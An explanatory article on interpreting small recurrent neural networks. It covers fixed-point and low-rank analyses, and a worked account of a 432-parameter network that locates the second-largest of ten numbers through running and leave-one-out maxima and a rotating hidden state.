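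The difference between a proof and an estimate matters in a dense network because an approximate account of the network leaves out many small terms. A proof has to bound all of them, so it is likely to be either very long or very weak. An estimate doesn't have to, but it can be wrong if the terms are related in a way nobody noticed, as they may well be in a trained network. For the comparator, the choice matters little because ARC's analysis of the six regions is close to a complete proof.

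### Does a correct number explain anything?

One objection is that someone could estimate a network's accuracy correctly and still not understand the network. Cumulant propagation computes its averages from long lists of covariances and higher cumulants, which give a reader little idea of what the network does. The goal of circuit discovery was to identify an algorithm, and knowing that a network is right 95% of the time doesn't identify one.

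ARC accepts most of this. In *Competing with sampling*, it says that an algorithm, rather than a person, would read the explanation and produce the estimates. It expects neural networks to contain structure too complicated for anyone to grasp fully, and an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to follow. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

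The aim is to predict rare failures. Suppose a disastrous output requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so finding a single case by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total. An algorithm could use this structure even if no person understood it.

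This reply works only if the aim is to predict how a network behaves rather than to learn how it computes. The two aims overlap more than the objection implies, because the principle requires estimates for many contexts and surprise accounting penalises explanations that merely list cases. In ARC's two smallest networks, the analysis that produced the estimate also led to a better network built by hand. But ARC also has good estimates for wide random networks, where there is no algorithm to understand. It has identified part of the algorithm in the 432-parameter network but can't turn that into an adequate estimate.

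## Recurrent networks: hidden-state dynamics and a 432-parameter test case

Unlike most of the earlier examples, ARC's 432-parameter network is recurrent. Its neurons affect one another at every step, so after a few steps a neuron's output can depend on everything the other neurons did before, which makes its own role hard to isolate. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Single cells often respond to complicated mixtures of things, but the combined activity of many cells follows fairly simple paths, so many neuroscientists describe how that activity changes over time instead of trying to give each cell a role. They develop these methods on artificial recurrent networks, where they can see all the weights.

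### Fixed points

We can picture the hidden state as a point that moves at every step. If the input stays constant, every move follows the same rule, $h_{t+1}=F(h_t)$. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the rule doesn't change, so $F(h^*)=h^*$.

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a way to find the fixed points of a trained network. It starts from many states that the network visits and adjusts each of them by gradient descent to reduce $\frac12\|F(h)-h\|^2$, which measures how far the state moves in one step. At a fixed point this quantity is zero. Near a fixed point, a linear function approximates the network well:

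$$h_{t+1}-h^*\approx J\,(h_t-h^*),$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the slopes of $F$ at $h^*$. The eigenvalues of $J$ show what happens to a small push away from the fixed point. The push shrinks along directions whose eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grows along directions whose eigenvalue is larger. Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate. If every push shrinks, the fixed point is an attractor. If some pushes shrink and others grow, it is a saddle point.

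A one-bit memory is the usual illustration. The network has to remember whether the last large input pulse was positive or negative. As *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains, such a network can have two attractors, one for each value of the bit, and a large enough pulse carries the state past a saddle point between them. A simple rule with this behaviour is

$$\kappa_{t+1}=2\tanh(\kappa_t)+u_t,$$

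where $u_t$ is the input and tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the rule has fixed points at 0 and at about ±1.915. A small push away from 0 doubles at each step, whereas a small push away from either of the others shrinks to about a sixth. If the state starts at 1.915, a pulse of −3 flips the bit and a pulse of −1 does not:

| Pulse | State after the pulse | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
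|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.08 | −1.59 | −1.84 | −1.90 |
| −1 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

This explanation uses no neurons. According to *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, attracting structures like these can help us understand a computation even when the responses of single neurons make no sense, and earlier work has linked saddle points to decision-making.

### Dense weights, few dimensions

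A network of 100 neurons can follow the one-variable rule exactly. Give neuron $j$ two numbers, $m_j$ and $n_j$, and let the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ be $m_in_j/100$. The resulting matrix has rank one. Whatever the neurons did at the last step, the sum that neuron $i$ receives from them is $m_i\kappa$, with

$$\kappa=\tfrac{1}{100}\sum_j n_j\tanh(v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is the previous sum in neuron $j$. The 100 sums therefore always lie on one line, and $\kappa$ gives the position along it. If every $m_j$ is 1 or −1, every $n_j$ is $2m_j$ and each neuron receives the input as $m_ju$, the network reproduces the rule for the one-bit memory.

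All 10,000 weights are 0.02 or −0.02, and no neuron has a role of its own. Removing one neuron only changes the 2 in the rule to 1.98, which moves the attractors from 1.915 to about 1.89. Any 51 of the neurons can still store a bit, though less robustly. As with the 100 equal neurons, no subset is special, but the single variable $\kappa$ describes the whole network.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose weights are the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank matrix. Despite the random part, the neurons' combined activity moves in few dimensions, and they could infer its path directly from the weights. They also worked out the smallest structure a given computation needs, and found that the range of possible computations grows quickly with the rank of that structure.

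What a network can do depends on how its neurons' numbers are distributed, as well as on its rank. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron's numbers as a random draw from a probability distribution, where a population is a group of neurons whose numbers come from the same Gaussian distribution. They found that the rank sets how many variables the network has, and the populations shape how those variables evolve. A single population severely restricts the possible behaviour, but with enough populations, a network of rank $R$ can approximate any dynamical system with $R$ variables.

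### Redrawing every neuron

This suggests a test for whether a trained network needs different kinds of neuron. In a low-rank network, all of a neuron's weights fit in a short list of its $m$ and $n$ values, its input weights and its output weight. The test works as follows:

1. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the lists of all the neurons, including how the entries vary together.
2. Draw a new list for every neuron from that distribution, and run the resulting network on the task.
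3. If it fails, sort the neurons into two populations, fit a Gaussian to each and draw again. Add more populations if necessary.

If the network still works after step 2, the individual neurons were interchangeable draws from one distribution. Valente, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, give the smallest rank and number of populations for four tasks:

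| What the network has to do | Rank | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Add up noisy evidence about a stimulus | 1 | 1 |
| Add up evidence about whichever of two stimuli a cue selects | 1 | 2 |
| Compare the sizes of two stimuli separated by a delay | 2 | 1 |
| Decide whether two items separated by a delay are the same | 2 | 2 |

Remembering a stimulus during a delay required a second variable. The two tasks where one input changes how the network should treat another required a second population.

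The reason lies in how steeply the neurons respond. Suppose a network has one population with an average of zero for every weight, and it receives stimuli $A$ and $B$. The effect of the stimuli on $\kappa$ is then approximately

$$g\,(c_A A+c_B B),$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ come from the weights and $g$ is the average slope of tanh over the neurons. A cue can reduce $g$ by pushing the neurons onto the flat part of the curve, but this weakens both stimuli equally. Two populations have separate slopes. If one carries $A$ and the other carries $B$, a cue can silence $B$ by pushing only the second population. The slope of tanh is 1 at 0 but only 0.07 at 2, so a push of that size would nearly remove the effect of $B$.

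The same group later repeated the test on more networks and also tried using a single population. The single-population networks did not perform the cue task accurately, even with a higher rank and further training after the redraw. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* also compared trained and redrawn networks on a cue task, this time with random, fixed stimulus and output weights and trained cue and recurrent weights. It again found that the solution relied on a non-random population structure.

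Networks trained on the same task can differ in how many populations they use. One network trained with different settings solved the cue task with three populations, plus a fourth group of neurons that took no part. A failed redraw can also be misleading, because it can happen even when the task needs only one population. If training starts from large random weights, the changes it makes become correlated with those starting weights. Redrawing the changes destroys this correlation, which can harm performance.

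Populations, like the neuron classes in Newgas's network, describe many neurons with a few rules. Both rely on averages over many neurons, which makes them hard to use on a layer of 16. If we redraw each $m_j$ in the one-bit memory from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and again set $n_j=2m_j$, the memory works only when the average of $2m_j^2$ exceeds 1. It practically always does with 512 neurons, but with 16, about one redraw in 20 fails even though the distribution is exactly right.

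### What a description of the dynamics leaves out

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* distinguishes three levels of explanation: the task, the rule by which the state changes, and the way neurons carry out that rule. Fixed points and low-dimensional variables belong to the second level. They can describe a network's algorithm without showing how the neurons implement it, which is what a circuit is meant to explain.

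A recurrent network's dynamics can't be deduced from its task alone, nor its circuit from its dynamics alone. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* describes a family of networks that all produce accurate muscle signals but have different internal dynamics. Pezon and colleagues (2026) show that circuits with quite different wiring can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics, although the wiring still limits which dynamics are possible and how single neurons respond. In a small enough network, one can at least read all the weights.

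### The running maximum

The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution and outputs the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. It has the same form as the two-number comparator, with 16 input weights, 256 weights between neurons and 160 output weights. After rescaling the neurons, which they number from 0 to 15, ARC's researchers noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other 14.

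Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the outputs of neurons 2 and 4 after $t$ steps. Their weights are close to 1, −1 or 0, which gives

$$a_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t+b_t),\qquad b_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-a_t-b_t).$$

Now let $M_t=\max(0,x_0,\dots,x_{t-1})$ be the largest number so far, or 0 if all of them are negative. The two outputs always add up to $M_t$. This is true at the start, when everything is 0. If it is true after $t$ steps, neuron 2 next becomes $M_t$, because $M_t$ is never negative. For neuron 4, the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)=\max(p,q)-q$ gives

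$$b_{t+1}=\max(x_t,M_t)-M_t=M_{t+1}-M_t.$$

The new outputs add up to $M_{t+1}$, so the claim holds at every step. Neuron 2 stores the maximum from one step ago, and neuron 4 records how much the latest number raised it.

Fixed-point analysis gives the same picture of this pair. Suppose neuron 2 holds a positive maximum $M$, neuron 4 is at 0 and no larger number arrives. The next state is again $(M,0)$, so there is a fixed point for every possible maximum. Near these states neuron 4 is off, and the matrix of slopes is

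$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvalue of 1 preserves the stored maximum, and the eigenvalue of 0 clears the record of the last increase. Fixed points are less helpful for the network as a whole, because a new number arrives at every step and the task ends after ten steps, so the state never has time to settle.

### Maxima that leave one number out

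Three more neurons take their inputs almost entirely from this group. Writing $c$, $d$ and $e$ for the outputs of neurons 6, 7 and 1, their rules are approximately

$$c_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t-x_t),\quad d_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t+b_t-x_t),\quad e_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_t+b_t+c_t-d_t-x_t).$$

Neuron 7 is the simplest. Since $a_t+b_t=M_t$, its output is $M_{t+1}-x_t$, the amount by which the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 uses $a_t$ alone, which is the maximum from one step earlier and therefore doesn't include the number before the latest one. After $t$ steps, its output is

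$$\max(0,x_0,\dots,x_{t-3},x_{t-1})-x_{t-1}.$$

This is a leave-one-out maximum, the largest of all the numbers except one, minus the most recent number. Neuron 1 goes one step further back. The difference $c_t-d_t$ corrects the running maximum by taking out $x_{t-2}$, and the next number then arrives. After $t$ steps, neuron 1 therefore holds

$$\max(0,x_0,\dots,x_{t-4},x_{t-2},x_{t-1})-x_{t-1}.$$

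The following table shows all five neurons on the sequence 0.6, 1.5, 0.9, 1.2, using the idealised weights:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is at 0.3 because 1.2 is 0.3 below the maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out the 0.9 and is also at 0.3, so 0.9 was not the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1.5 and drops to 0, so 1.5 was the maximum and 1.2, the largest of the remaining numbers, is the second-largest in the sequence.

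A full set of ten such features would give the position of the largest number and the size of the second-largest, but not the second-largest's position. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that forms all ten features with 22 neurons and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. The features are wrong when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, because the maximum they use can't fall below 0. This happens in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, or about 1.1%, which is close to the handmade network's error rate. ARC doesn't say whether these are the sequences the network gets wrong.

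### Where the analysis stopped

The handmade network shows that leave-one-out maxima are a workable way to do the task, but the trained network may do it differently. It has six more neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones.

The five neurons were also the easiest to understand. Together they have 85 incoming weights, but the rules above use only 15, and ARC's researchers treated the other 70 as zero. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are more densely connected, so their rules would be much longer. The incoming weights of those 11 neurons and all the output weights make up 347 of the network's 432 parameters.

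The approximations are a further difficulty, because each neuron inherits errors from the neurons that feed into it, and these errors can build up over time. As a hypothetical example, if neuron 2 kept only 98% of its value at each step, a stored maximum would shrink by 17% over nine steps. ARC's researchers did not calculate the effect of these errors, but they report that it becomes increasingly significant for the more complex neurons.

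### What readers found

Several people worked on the network after ARC published it. They shared their results in comments under ARC's post, some with code, and nobody has formally reviewed them.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Let $M_t$ be the largest number so far, $S_t$ the second-largest and $\delta$ the number of steps since the largest arrived. According to the reader's comment under ARC's post, the sum that each of these neurons receives from the hidden state is close to

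$$\alpha(\delta)\,M_t+\beta(\delta)\,\max(S_t,0),$$

where each neuron has its own coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance (an $R^2$ of 0.992), although the figure falls to about 95% on some subsets of the data.

For three of these neurons, ARC's rules already imply a formula of this kind. Neuron 7 receives $M_t$ whatever the delay. Neuron 6 receives $\max(S_t,0)$ if the largest number has just arrived and $M_t$ otherwise. Neuron 1 makes the same switch if the largest number arrived one step earlier. The fit therefore supports ARC's analysis and mainly adds to it by covering neuron 8. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the coefficients and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. An $R^2$ of 0.992 still leaves a typical error of about 9% of the spread, which could change the answer when the second-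 and third-largest numbers are close.

Another reader, Martin Keane, started with ablations, found that almost every one reduced accuracy dramatically, and concluded that the network uses all its neurons. The comments don't give a figure for each neuron, and removing neurons in groups would provide stronger evidence. But the result is what ARC's rules predict for the neurons with known roles. If we set neuron 2 to zero throughout the sequence 0.6, 1.5, 0.9, 1.2, the network loses the 1.5 by the last step, and neuron 7 outputs 0 instead of 0.3. Neurons 6 and 1 depend on the same stored maximum. Almost every neuron therefore contributes to the network's accuracy, and at least five have roles that can each be described in one line.

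Keane also simplified the input by setting all but the two largest numbers to zero. The network was right every time on these inputs, and its behaviour was easier to follow. Keane provisionally sorted the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons and "bridge" neurons, with neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. If the largest number comes first, a different set of comparators switches off for each gap between the two numbers. If it comes second, it switches off all the comparators.

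### A rotating state

Most of the position code seems to come from rotation. Keane reports that the hidden state spirals from step to step, and that the output weights convert its angle into scores for the ten positions.

As an idealised example, suppose the second-largest number sets the state at an angle of 0°, and every later step turns it by 36°. If the number arrives at position 6, three steps remain before the end, and the final angle is 108°. If it arrives at position 5, the final angle is 144°. Each position has its own final angle, and its output weights can point in that direction. The right position then scores 1 and its neighbours score $\cos 36°$, or 0.81. Like the clock and pizza networks, this network would store a number as an angle, but the rotation would come from applying the same weights repeatedly.

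The two largest numbers both leave a trace, so the network also has to tell them apart. Keane compared pairs of sequences in which the largest and second-largest numbers swap places. The main spiral has the same shape in both, and the final states differ by

$$f(m)-f(s),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. This difference is about a quarter as large as the main spiral and lies in nearly the same few dimensions. Its effect on the output is to lower the score for the largest number's position and raise the score for the second-largest's.

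This is the kind of description neuroscientists give, a path through a few dimensions with a readout, and it assigns no roles to neurons. So far it comes from observing the hidden state rather than from the weights. A commenter therefore asked whether Keane could turn it into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of measuring them.

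### Fixing which neurons are on

Keane's next step was closer to that. Once we know which neurons are on at each step, the rest is matrix multiplication. Let $D_t$ be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for every neuron that is on at step $t$ and 0 everywhere else. When only two numbers are nonzero, no input arrives after the second one, and $k$ further steps multiply the hidden state by

$$\Phi=D_kW^{hh}\,D_{k-1}W^{hh}\cdots D_1W^{hh}.$$

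In the simple case of neurons 2 and 4, neuron 2 stays on and neuron 4 stays off until a new maximum arrives, so every factor is the earlier matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0. Multiplying that matrix by itself leaves it unchanged, so the pair can hold a maximum for any number of steps.

The method works because the activation patterns are fairly stable. Keane found that changing the positions and sizes of the two numbers seldom made a neuron switch on or off, and that the pattern after a number arrives is predictable. Each placement of the two numbers has its own map $\Phi$. Combined with the output weights, the maps have only two or three effective dimensions:

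| Order of the two numbers | Size of the largest eigenvalue of $\Phi$ | Share of the variance in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 0.76 to 1.05 | 94–98% from three dimensions |
| Second-largest first | 1.37 to 2.91 | 87–93% from one dimension |

Judging by the eigenvalues, the network seems to process the two orders quite differently. When the largest number comes first, the state after the second number stays roughly the same size or shrinks, while in the other order parts of it grow.

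Each map is simple, but there are many of them. Two numbers can occupy ten positions in 90 ways, counting both orders, so together the maps are closer to a list of cases than to a single algorithm. The spiral may be why the maps resemble one another, and a complete explanation would derive all of them from the spiral.

### From a description to an estimate

Keane's simplification to two nonzero numbers also removes the network's errors, which occur on 4.7% of ordinary sequences. The other eight numbers must therefore cause these errors by adding to the sums and changing which neurons are on. An account of the two-number case can't predict how often the errors occur.

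These two descriptions constrain the network's accuracy only loosely, though neither was meant as an estimate of it. If we estimated 100% from the two-number case, we would be off by 4.7 percentage points, which is the typical error from running the network on about 20 random sequences. If we assumed that the trained network was as accurate as ARC's handmade one, we would be off by 3.7 points, which is the typical error from about 33 random sequences.

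ARC has publicly challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. One can again test a method by averaging its error over noisy copies of the network. Averaging over networks trained from different random starting weights is another check, but it takes more computation. AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same size, and a good method should also work on them.

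No solution seems to have appeared yet. ARC says matching sampling on most of its larger networks, including this one, would be a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution to combine features such as the leave-one-out maxima with the symmetries that helped in the smaller networks, and to rely mainly on an algorithm. The features would give a short description of typical behaviour, and the algorithm would have to track how the eight remaining numbers change that behaviour.
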